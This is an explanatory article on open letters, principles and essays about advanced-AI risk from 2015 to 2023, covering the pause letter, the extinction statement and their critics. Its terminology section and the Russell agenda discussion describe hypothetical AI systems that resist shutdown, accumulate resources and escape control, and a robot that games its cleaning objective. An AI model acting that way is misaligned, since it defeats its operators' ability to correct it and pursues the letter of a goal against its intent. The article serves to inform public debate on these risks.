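# Public Statements on Advanced AI: Open Letters, Essays and Manifestos on Its Risks and the Case for Rapid Progress

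## What the statements argue about, and the first ones, 2015 to 2017

Since 2015, scientists, company heads, investors, campaigners and employees of AI companies have published open letters, essays and manifestos about how fast companies should build advanced artificial intelligence and under what rules. An open letter is a public text that makes a specific request and lists the people or organisations who endorse it. Essays and manifestos are usually signed by one person or a few, and some make no request.

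The authors disagree about which danger matters most. Some argue that advanced AI could kill or disempower everyone. Others point to the damage AI systems already do through discrimination, labour exploitation, fraud and the concentration of power, and complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from it. Still others think slowing AI would do more harm, because it would also delay new medicines and wealth. These views aren't strictly incompatible, since a technology can do damage now and become more dangerous later, but in practice they compete for attention and lead to very different requests.

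### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one when it came out in March 2023, but it stopped being one long ago.

Superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. An example would be a system that outdid the best chemists, lawyers and programmers at their own work, and nearly everyone else at theirs. A chess program that no person can beat does not qualify, because it can only play chess.

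Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) borrows an example from a textbook to show how this can fail. A robot vacuum cleaner that can empty its own container is told to clean up as much dirt as possible. The designer wants a clean floor, but the robot follows the instruction by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.

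Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It can happen even if the system has no malice. If a system picks whichever actions best complete its task, it has a reason to prevent its operators from switching it off, because it can't complete the task once it is off.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in the 1960s, and Scott Alexander quoted his description in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a May 2015 essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better one, and so on. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

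Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence from May 2023, lists it alongside pandemics and nuclear war. "Existential risk" also covers a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a world where everybody survives but lives under a tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow.

### Five questions to put to a statement

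The texts range from one sentence to many pages, and the same few questions help in comparing them.

1. What harm or benefit do the authors claim? "Pitfalls" and "the death of everyone" are both claims of harm, but they commit a signatory to very different things.
2. By what mechanism? If the authors give the steps, a critic can look for the one that fails.
3. Who must carry the burden of proof? Perhaps developers must show that a system is safe before they build it, or perhaps critics must show that it is dangerous before anybody restricts it. Where evidence is thin, this choice often settles the argument.
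4. What do the authors ask for, and from whom?
5. Who signed, and what did signing cost them?

### The research letter of January 2015

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that began work on large-scale risks from technology in 2014, organised both of the early statements. In early January 2015 it brought AI researchers to San Juan to meet experts in economics, law and ethics. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) describes a meeting without journalists, where nobody could share a talk without the speaker's consent. Galef announced the resulting letter on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015).

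The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is four paragraphs long and mostly cheerful. The signatories expect huge benefits and call the eradication of disease and poverty "not unfathomable". They recommend "expanded research" to make AI systems robust and beneficial, by which they mean "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They mention "potential pitfalls" but don't name any, and the body doesn't contain the words "risk", "superintelligence" or "regulation".

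A mechanism appears only in the attached research agenda, which Russell and colleagues later published as the article with the vacuum cleaner example. Much of the agenda concerns the near future: which jobs will be automated first, who is liable when a self-driving car crashes, whether a ban on autonomous weapons could work, and how surveillance affects privacy. The technical part has four headings. Verification means proving that a system has the properties its designers specified. Validity means ensuring that a system that meets its specification doesn't also do things nobody wanted. Security means keeping outsiders from manipulating the system, and control means enabling people to fix it once it is running.

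The gap between verification and validity matters most for the later debate. A proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Such a proof protects nobody if φ is false in the real world or if ψ was the wrong thing to require, as in the vacuum cleaner example. More proofs won't fix a wrong requirement, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check ψ against.

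Russell and colleagues then apply the same headings to systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. They set out the worry about shutdown and add that a capable system would tend to gather resources, because information and freedom of action help with almost any goal. They also note that Gödel's incompleteness theorem blocks the obvious way for a program that rewrites itself to prove its successors reliable. They do not claim that any of this will happen, and they quote an earlier expert panel's "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion".

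They can make this concession because their argument requires only a "non-negligible" probability that researchers will build such systems. They compare this to home insurance, where a small chance of fire justifies modest spending. To warn against confident dismissal, they recall that Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived the chain reaction. The anecdote is limited evidence, since AI has its own history of overoptimistic forecasts. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, complained that hype had "killed AI four times" in five decades. Still, errors in both directions are a reason for uncertainty, which is all the insurance argument requires about probability.

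The insurance argument also depends on the precaution being cheap. A precaution that costs *c* is worth buying if it lowers the probability of a loss *L* by more than *c*/*L*. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, as GeekWire reported. Against a loss of $1 trillion, which is far less than the end of civilisation, that sum is worth spending if it lowers the probability by more than 1 in 100,000. Few people could be confident that it would not. For a halt to AI training, *c* is far larger than for a research grant, especially for anyone who expects AI to cure diseases. Whether a halt is worthwhile then depends on the actual probabilities, and people who agreed on the cheap precaution may no longer agree.

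*Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), reported that over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the letter at launch. The institute's counter later reached 11,251. Signatories included all three founders of the AI company DeepMind, the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, Musk, and the physicist Stephen Hawking. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studied the dangers of superintelligence, also signed, as did Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, who later argued in print that experts did not regard superintelligence as a threat. Most of the prominent signatories worked in or near AI, and the letter recommended more research on AI, so they gave up very little by signing.

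### The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017

Two years later the institute tried to get much the same community to agree on norms. It held its second conference in January 2017 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to draw up safety guidelines for genetic engineering. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers drafted the principles. They distilled existing reports into a list, surveyed the invited guests, and revised the list. At the conference small groups argued over the wording, and the organisers then polled everyone on each version. They kept only the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported.

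The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) cover many ordinary topics, such as privacy, shared prosperity, and explanations that a human authority can audit when courts use AI. Two principles concern races. Under Principle 5, developers "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Principle 18 reads "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided", without specifying who should avoid it.

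The last five principles cover subjects that the 2015 letter did not. Principle 21 calls for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks", in proportion to their expected impact. Principle 22 would put AI systems that improve or copy themselves under "strict safety and control measures". Principle 23 would allow superintelligence only to serve widely shared ethical ideals and all humanity "rather than one state or organization".

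The harm is explicit this time, but the drafters mention corner-cutting and self-improvement without explaining how either leads to disaster. The burden of proof has shifted slightly towards developers. "Expected impact" multiplies the size of a harm by its probability, so even a small chance of extinction would justify a lot of planning, but the drafters assign nobody to make the estimates. Principle 6 requires AI systems to be safe, and verifiably so "where applicable and feasible", so developers can skip verification whenever it is hard. The principles contain no deadline, sanction or regulator. When California's legislature endorsed them, the Future of Life Institute acknowledged in *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) that they "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

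More than 800 people had signed within the month, according to GeekWire, including Musk, Hawking, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The institute's counter has since reached 5,720. The Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) also lists Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who would later run the rival AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, though attending is weaker evidence of agreement than signing.

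The institute's own interviews suggest that people who supported a principle may not have agreed on what it meant, even when support reached 90%. Principle 19 advises against "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed and agreed, but added that "this principle bothers me" because he read it as implying that superhuman AI was close. He worried far more about job losses and about terrorists misusing AI. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer security researcher, read the same sentence as advice to assume that AI will become maximally capable and to prepare for that. A procedure that discards everything below 90% support will tend to keep sentences that people can interpret in different ways.

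The people polled were also a selected group. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, object that the institute invited technologists with money at stake and gave the public no part in setting the agenda. They name leading critics of the industry, including Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Joy Buolamwini, who neither attended nor signed. They also argue that the principles divert attention from known harms to speculative ones. That is too strong as a description of the text, since 18 of the 23 principles come before the "longer-term" heading and several deal with privacy, courts and the sharing of wealth. But no principle mentions discrimination or the working conditions behind AI systems. Their objection to how the institute chose the participants and set the agenda is harder to answer, since Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 meeting, had himself warned that the Asilomar model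 would come too late once corporate scientists dominated a field.

### Why both sides could sign, and what changed

Alexander's 2015 essay gives the best contemporary explanation. In his reading, sceptics and believers agreed that a few bright people should start on the problem and that nobody should panic or ban AI research. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, repeated the observation on the institute's site. Alexander was worried about AI himself and had help from the institute's staff, so he had reason to play down the disagreement, but his main example holds up. LeCun, the best-known sceptic, thought an AI uprising very unlikely and very far off, but still wanted people to "design precautionary measures". Alexander thought the remaining dispute was about timing, with some researchers expecting to deal with the problem when it came and others fearing that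 AI might improve too fast for that.

An enthusiast for rapid progress gave up nothing by signing. Effective accelerationism, the movement to develop AI as fast as possible, began in 2022, but an early version of its complaint appeared in 2015. Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, attacked the safety agenda as "Luddite-induced paranoia" that might reduce AI funding. Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, replied that the goal was "not to slow down AI research, but to ensure its continuation". They pointed out that AI investment had hit a record during the debate. This was a fair answer to Atkinson's worry about funding, though they could give it only because they were not asking anyone to stop.

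The truce also depended on the expectation that human-level AI was decades away. In Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, Toby Walsh, an Australian AI professor who had signed both texts, called Musk alarmist. Most of the 300 leading researchers Walsh had surveyed thought machines as smart as humans were at least 50 years away. He expected safety researchers to have developed safeguards by then.

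ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and GPT-4, which followed in March 2023, made that timetable hard to rely on. Anyone could try these general-purpose systems, and they were improving within months. Within weeks of GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause, quoting the Asilomar principle on planning and care as a standard that the laboratories were failing to meet. The biologists of the 1970s had halted their experiments before writing rules, whereas AI researchers faced a request to halt six years after writing their principles. Agreeing to a pause meant giving something up, and the coalition split over it. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes an "identity-based conflict" between people concerned with AI's existing social effects and people concerned with its future dangers. Fortune (2023) reported a division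 among the experts. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had all signed the 2015 letter, but by the summer of 2023, of the three, only Hinton and Bengio were warning that AI might end humanity.

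## The call for a six-month pause, March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a Future of Life Institute open letter dated 22 March and published on 29 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute's staff wrote the text after consulting Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI non-profits. The other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign.

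### The argument and the request

"Pause Giant AI Experiments" presents the harms as four questions. Should we let machines fill our information channels with propaganda? Should we automate every job, even the fulfilling ones? Should we build nonhuman minds that might one day outsmart and replace us? Should we risk losing control of civilisation? The first two are about damage that systems like GPT-4 might do soon, and the last two are about systems nobody had built.

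The letter raises the prospect of replacement by machines as a question, which commits signatories to less than a prediction would. Someone who thought replacement very unlikely could still sign if they agreed that "unelected tech leaders" should not decide alone whether to risk it. The letter does not contain the word "extinction".

The letter attributes the danger to competition between laboratories, which it describes as an "out-of-control race" to build minds that even their creators cannot reliably control. It doesn't explain how a system would escape control, but cites twelve works in a footnote, including Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The footnote also cites the paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", whose authors promptly objected that the danger lay in exploitative companies and not in imaginary digital minds.

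The letter puts the burden of proof on developers, who should build powerful systems only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable. The Asilomar principles had required verification only where it was feasible. The letter then quotes OpenAI, which had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems and to limit the growth of computing power, and replies, "That point is now." The quotation is effective because it leaves OpenAI to argue only about timing.

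The letter calls for a pause that is public and verifiable and includes all key actors. If the companies can't agree on one quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts should write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. Other AI research could continue. The letter also calls on governments to set up AI regulators, track large pools of computing power, require watermarks on synthetic content, establish audits and certification, make developers liable for harm, fund safety research, and prepare institutions for economic and political disruption. In April the institute turned much of this list into a policy paper. *FLI report* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) lists the paper's seven recommendations, starting with mandatory third-party auditing.

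### The signatures, real and false

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatures on launch day, and the institute's counter has since reached 31,810. Bengio, Russell and Musk signed, as did Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, historian Yuval Noah Harari and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported that employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also signed, but nobody from OpenAI.

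Some of the early signatures were forged, including those of Sam Altman, the Chinese president Xi Jinping, and LeCun, who had signed the 2015 letter. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, told Gorrell in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that the signatures of Altman and Bill Gates were fake and that the institute had tightened its checks. Altman's name then reappeared, along with the rapper Ja Rule's. The institute stopped displaying new names while it caught up, and blamed the fake signatures on a leak of the letter before its planned release. It told Vice that it had verified every signatory through direct communication, but in its own notices it vouched only for the names near the top of the list, so those are more reliable.

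Most academics risked little by signing, and Musk may even have stood to gain. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman said that Musk wanted rivals to stop so that he could catch up, and Business Insider's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2023) reported that Musk had just bought thousands of the processors used to train AI. Fortune noted that by July he had launched his own AI company, xAI. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that Musk had no part in drafting the letter. However, *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023), a Reuters report published by Aaj News, named Musk's foundation as the institute's main funder. Even if Hoffman's charge is true, it concerns one signatory and doesn't show that the request was bad.

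### What the signatories expected

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two MIT students, wrote *Why They're Worried* to find out what the less famous experts among the signatories thought. They contacted the first hundred signatories who had public email addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. Their 143 emails brought 37 contributions, including 21 interviews. The contributors were on five continents and ranged from retired academics to company heads. All of them approved how the students represented them.

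Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. Few agreed with even most of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole text.

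The signatories wanted the letter to get attention. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought it gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators. Others wanted the public to notice, and Joe Kwon, an AI researcher, said he would be happy with that even if the moratorium failed. A large majority did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears and worried instead about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs, and the power of a few companies. James Koppel, an exception, argued that if powerful AI had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity, nobody should pursue it.

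The sample is small and heavy with MIT addresses, and three quarters of the people contacted never contributed. The students, who wrote the paper for a course, admit to "unabashed sampling bias". Their sample can't be used to estimate what share of the 30,000 signatories doubted the pause. But some of the experts whose names made the letter credible rejected much of its content, so the list of signatories shouldn't be read as 30,000 endorsements of a moratorium. All the contributors did agree that companies were moving too fast.

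Tegmark told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause. He said his main goal was to make people feel safe asking whether to slow down, without being called Luddites.

### Measuring the threshold

To comply, a laboratory would have needed to know which models were "more powerful than GPT-4". Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", told Reuters that this was unclear. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) answered that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for power, so a pause could cover runs above some threshold, but it didn't give a number for that threshold.

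A common estimate of a language model's training computation is *C* ≈ 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and *D* is the number of word fragments in the training text. OpenAI had published neither figure for GPT-4, so a rival couldn't calculate whether its next model would exceed GPT-4's total. OpenAI could have disclosed that total, or the laboratories could have agreed on a round number as the limit.

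A limit on computation has a more basic problem, which is that it restricts the size of a training run and not what the model can do. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same computation, so a fixed limit becomes less restrictive each year. The effect is small over six months but large over ten years. Tegmark recognised this problem and told Albergotti that the trend towards smaller, efficient models was "even more scary", because developers were using extra hardware to make up for poor software.

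Speaking at MIT in April, Altman said the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". OpenAI was building additions to GPT-4 that raised their own safety issues, which the letter did not address. For example, a company can connect an existing model to people's email without a larger training run, so the pause would not have applied.

### Verifying a pause

The letter called for a verifiable pause but named nobody to verify it. Altman said at MIT that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not "for some time". If that was true, OpenAI was already meeting the letter's main request, but outsiders had only his word for it.

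Tegmark later noted that large computing centres draw megawatts of power and are visible from space, and suggested that, because few companies make the chips, governments could require sellers to identify their big customers. This would locate the centres but not show whether they were training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one, since the same machines can do both. To find out, an inspector would need access to the site or its records, and the letter proposed no body with the power to demand either.

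Gates and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, thought a pause would be impractical and almost impossible to enforce without governments. This is a strong objection to a voluntary pause, and the drafters had partly conceded it by asking governments to step in. But legislatures seldom pass a law and hire inspectors to enforce it within six months.

### What the six months were for

According to the letter, laboratories would use the pause to develop and implement protocols that made systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The phrase comes from criminal trials, but the letter supports it by citing the OECD's AI principles, which set a weaker standard, that systems pose no "unreasonable safety risk". Most people consider driving a modern car a reasonable risk, but few would call it safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Developers could not explain why GPT-4 produced the answers it did, so they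 had little chance of meeting the stricter standard within six months.

Bengio told reporters that governments needed the pause to understand and audit the systems. The institute mainly hoped that the competing companies would use it to coordinate, and admitted that the wider governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". The letter gives both a time period and a standard for resuming, but doesn't specify which should prevail if the period ends before the standard is met.

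This ambiguity weakens the institute's reply to people who feared that a pause would help China. The institute said six months was too short for anyone to catch up, which is reasonable if the pause lasts exactly six months. But the letter called for "at least" six, and the institute expected the work to take longer. A pause long enough to finish the work could also be long enough for a rival to catch up, unless the rival paused too.

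Tegmark thought China would cooperate out of self-interest. He said its government had restrained its technology companies more than the American government had, and was terrified that a Chinese company might build a superintelligence and overthrow the Communist Party. The restraint is evidence that Beijing can control its companies, but much weaker evidence that it would give up frontier models that the state itself controlled. Dario Amodei of Anthropic later judged that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense.

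### Yudkowsky's objection that the letter asked for too little

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had signed the 2015 letter, refused to sign this one. He wrote in TIME on 29 March that a six-month moratorium would be better than none but would not solve the problem.

1. What matters is intelligence beyond the human level, and a laboratory could cross a critical threshold without noticing.
2. Nobody knows how to make an AI care about people. Without that, a superhuman AI would treat humans as material for something else, and humans would lose any conflict with it.
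3. Researchers normally learn from failures. Here the first serious failure would kill everyone, so they would have to succeed on the first critical attempt.
4. AI took more than 60 years to reach its present abilities, and making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long.

If all this is right, a six-month pause is useless, and the letter's critics were arguing over a detail. The second step is the weak point. Yudkowsky compares humanity to a ten-year-old playing chess against a top program, which supports his view of who would win a conflict but not that there would be one. For that he relies on the claim that present methods will probably produce AI that is indifferent to humans, but not knowing how to guarantee a good outcome doesn't make a bad one nearly certain. The third step is also disputable. If AI improves gradually, researchers can practise on weaker systems first, though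 the lessons may not carry over to stronger ones.

He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the big computing clusters, track every processor sold, and cap the computation allowed for training. They would lower the cap as algorithms improved, because better algorithms would let developers train more capable systems under a fixed cap. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, the others should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

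Some readers took this as a call for violence or for nuclear strikes. In additions on 30 and 31 March, Yudkowsky replied that all law rests on force, that lawful force differs from private violence, and that he opposed the first use of nuclear weapons. The nuclear risk he meant was retaliation by a country whose data centre the allies had bombed. He conceded that treaties normally bind only those who sign them, but cited Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi reactor as a precedent for acting against an outsider. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

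Whether to risk nuclear war to prevent extinction by AI depends almost entirely on how likely that extinction is. Suppose someone considers nuclear war a tenth as bad as human extinction. If they think AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, they should accept at most a 1 in 100 chance of nuclear war to remove that danger completely. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's near-certainty could accept far more. He had answered the enforcement question that the Future of Life Institute left open, but only people whose estimates are close to his would want to accept the risk of nuclear war that his answer involves.

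### PauseAI

In May 2023 the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma put his job as a chief executive on hold and founded PauseAI, a protest movement, in Utrecht. PauseAI demands a temporary halt to training the most powerful general AI systems, until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Its position therefore falls between the other two, since its pause would end when this condition is met rather than on a set date. It also wants an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would permit training only where developers can guarantee safety, and release only after tests find no dangerous capabilities.

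The first protest took place that month outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. A year later, members protested in thirteen countries before an AI summit in Seoul. Meindertsma wanted binding treaties and pointed to the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals. The comparison makes the proposal look more feasible than it is, because chemical companies could sell substitutes for the gases they gave up, while an AI company has no obvious substitute for a more capable model.

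### What the laboratories did next

No leading laboratory announced a pause. On 10 May, seven weeks after the date on the letter, Google (2023) said that its next-generation model, Gemini, was "still in training". This looks like the kind of project the letter was meant to stop. OpenAI went on building products on GPT-4, and Meta released Llama 2, an open-weight model that anyone could download, run and modify. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI on a Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* (2023) reported "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown" by the end of May.

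Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that many company leaders had privately wanted to pause but "no company can pause alone". He named none of them, so the claim is hard to check, though several of Struckman and Kupiec's interviewees also blamed competition. He still considered the letter a success, citing hearings in the US Senate and Britain's plan for a global summit on AI safety. The letter probably helped, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 were drawing politicians' attention at the same time, so its effect can't be cleanly separated from theirs. Much more clearly, the letter failed to slow the industry. A year later, Aguirre described "vast investments" in infrastructure for training still larger systems in *The Pause Letter* (2024).

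By September 2023, when the six months ran out, the institute had changed its request. Tegmark now wanted developers to hold back more powerful models until they met agreed safety standards, rather than for a fixed term.

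## The extinction statement of May 2023 and the objection from present harms

On 30 May 2023, two months after the call for a pause, the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement. The signatories declared that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked it alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was short enough for Meyer (2023) to quote in full in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*. More than 350 people signed at launch, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei).

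### What the signatories agreed to

Everyone who signed the statement accepted that AI might kill all humans and that the world should try to make this less likely, but they could disagree about nearly everything else.

The statement does not specify how AI could cause extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two scenarios that researchers usually have in mind. In the first, people use AI, deliberately or by accident, to create something like a deadly engineered virus. In the second, an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human survival and resists being shut down. The first scenario doesn't require superintelligence, so someone who found the second absurd could still sign the statement.

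The statement also gives no probability of extinction. If AI had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing the 8 billion people now alive, the expected toll would be 8 million deaths, so a person who put the risk that low could sign as readily as one who put it at one in two. The statement proposes no policy, so a supporter of the pause could sign, and so could a company head who thought the best precaution was for his own laboratory, which he considered careful, to develop advanced AI first.

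These omissions were deliberate. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that listing 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message. He wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the specific dangers and remedies. The organisers first showed the text to a few prominent researchers, including Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely. It then reached the laboratories, where some employees signed.

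The organisers also wanted to create "common knowledge". A researcher who privately fears extinction may keep quiet because she thinks her colleagues would find it ridiculous. If she and hundreds of them sign, they all learn that the others share the fear. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such concerns only in private. The names mattered much more than the argument for this purpose, so it was important that they were real. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact. Somebody had forged Altman's name on the pause letter, but he did sign this statement.

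The press release goes further than the statement itself, describing the coalition as "establishing" extinction risk as one of the world's most important problems. Signatures can show that many experts are worried, which was news to much of the public in 2023, but not how large the danger is. The experts were not unanimous, either. Yann LeCun did not sign, nor did any of Meta's leaders.

The three company heads who signed were admitting that their own industry might end humanity, which caused them some embarrassment. The statement did not oblige them to change anything, and they kept building the technology in competition with each other, which made critics suspicious of their motives.

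### The present-harms position

The best-known critics began making their case before ChatGPT. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models were becoming too big. A language model learns to predict which words are likely to come next in a text. Bender and her colleagues called it a "stochastic parrot" because, in their view, it strings words together by probability without reference to meaning.

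Much of the paper is about training data. OpenAI collected GPT-2's training text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. The developers of another large dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them related to sex. The filter probably excluded pornography, but also pages where gay and transgender people wrote about their own lives. A bigger dataset doesn't correct these distortions, because they come from who writes online and what developers choose to keep. Bender and colleagues recommended that developers collect only as much text as they can afford to document, so that others can trace a harmful output to its source.

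They also worried that people trust fluent text. In one example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his Facebook greeting, "good morning", into "attack them". No one was answerable for the threatening words because no person had written them. The paper also cites an estimate that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. The 284 tonnes include an automated search for a good design. Training one ordinary model of the time took about as much energy as a flight across the United States. The paper argues that the environmental harm is unfair because people in the Maldives may lose their homes to rising seas, while companies build the models mainly for English speakers. This argument doesn't depend on the larger estimate.

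The phrase "stochastic parrot" has proved a poor guide to what language models would become able to do, since later models do work that would require understanding in a person. The argument about harm holds up better because it assumes only that models reproduce patterns in their data and that people believe what they read, which they may do more readily as models improve.

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied to the pause letter in March with *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They named three harms that were already happening: companies exploited workers and took data without permission, synthetic media spread prejudice and polluted public information, and a few people gained power at everyone else's expense. They wrote that "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." They saw the race to build larger models as a series of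 business decisions that regulators could change.

They asked companies to make clear when people are looking at synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and take responsibility for what their products generate. They asked regulators to prevent exploitative labour practices. They also wanted decisions to involve the people most affected, including the workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering models' outputs and the artists whose work companies use without paying.

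Gebru and colleagues overstated their case when they wrote that the pause letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. The letter proposed liability for developers and watermarking for synthetic content, and they endorsed watermarking themselves. Their complaint fits the extinction statement much better, since it proposes no policies.

Someone who fears extinction can accept everything Gebru and colleagues ask for. An AI system can't escape control unless a company builds it and switches it on, so the builders would be responsible for that disaster too. But accountability often works after the event, through lawsuits and fines, which would be impossible after extinction. Rules to prevent it have to work in advance. Disclosure might help, though an inspector can't tell from a model's training data whether the model will resist being shut down.

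### The TESCREAL argument

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres also tried to explain why people in the industry talk about extinction. Torres set out their answer in June 2023 in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. The acronym, TESCREAL, stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are about using technology to surpass human limits. Rationalists try to reason better, effective altruists try to do as much good as possible, and longtermists give great weight to people who might live in the far future.

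Torres argues that these movements share members and the hope that immortal "posthumans" will spread through space. They regard artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as people across a wide range of tasks, as the quickest way to bring that future about. In Torres's view, their fear of extinction comes from the same hope, because the posthumans will never exist if AGI kills everyone. On this account, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed it up, share a worldview but disagree about tactics.

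Torres thinks longtermism is dangerous partly because of its arithmetic. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that the future could contain 10<sup>58</sup> digital people. If so, lowering the chance of extinction by one part in 10<sup>40</sup> would be worth 10<sup>18</sup> lives, millions of times the number of people who have ever lived. The 1.3 billion people now in poverty hardly count by comparison. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, adds that the worldview descends from twentieth-century eugenics and that its adherents use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

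Ozy Brennan replied in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan grants that the label can help outsiders notice assumptions that people in Silicon Valley take for granted, but argues that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the ideas as accepting them all. Many effective altruists who worry about AI are not transhumanists. Brennan adds that people who fear AI generally expect it soon, and that they disagree with Torres on a factual question, how dangerous AI will be in the next few decades.

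Brennan is right that the fear doesn't require longtermism, since the 8 million expected deaths in the earlier example are all of people alive today. The label also doesn't fit every signatory. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben and Angela Kane, a former UN disarmament chief, don't obviously belong to any of the seven movements. A belief with disreputable origins can still be true, so the history is more useful for explaining who set the agenda than for judging the belief. Jaan Tallinn, for example, was an early investor in DeepMind and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, so the people warning about AGI were sometimes also the people building it.

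In the academic version of the paper, published in 2024, Gebru and Torres make a separate argument that deserves more attention than the acronym. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because researchers can develop safety protocols for such systems. An engineer can test translation software against a specification, but nobody has a specification for a system meant to do everything. Developers can still test a general system for particular dangers, such as helping someone make a virus, but passing those tests reveals little about dangers nobody thought of.

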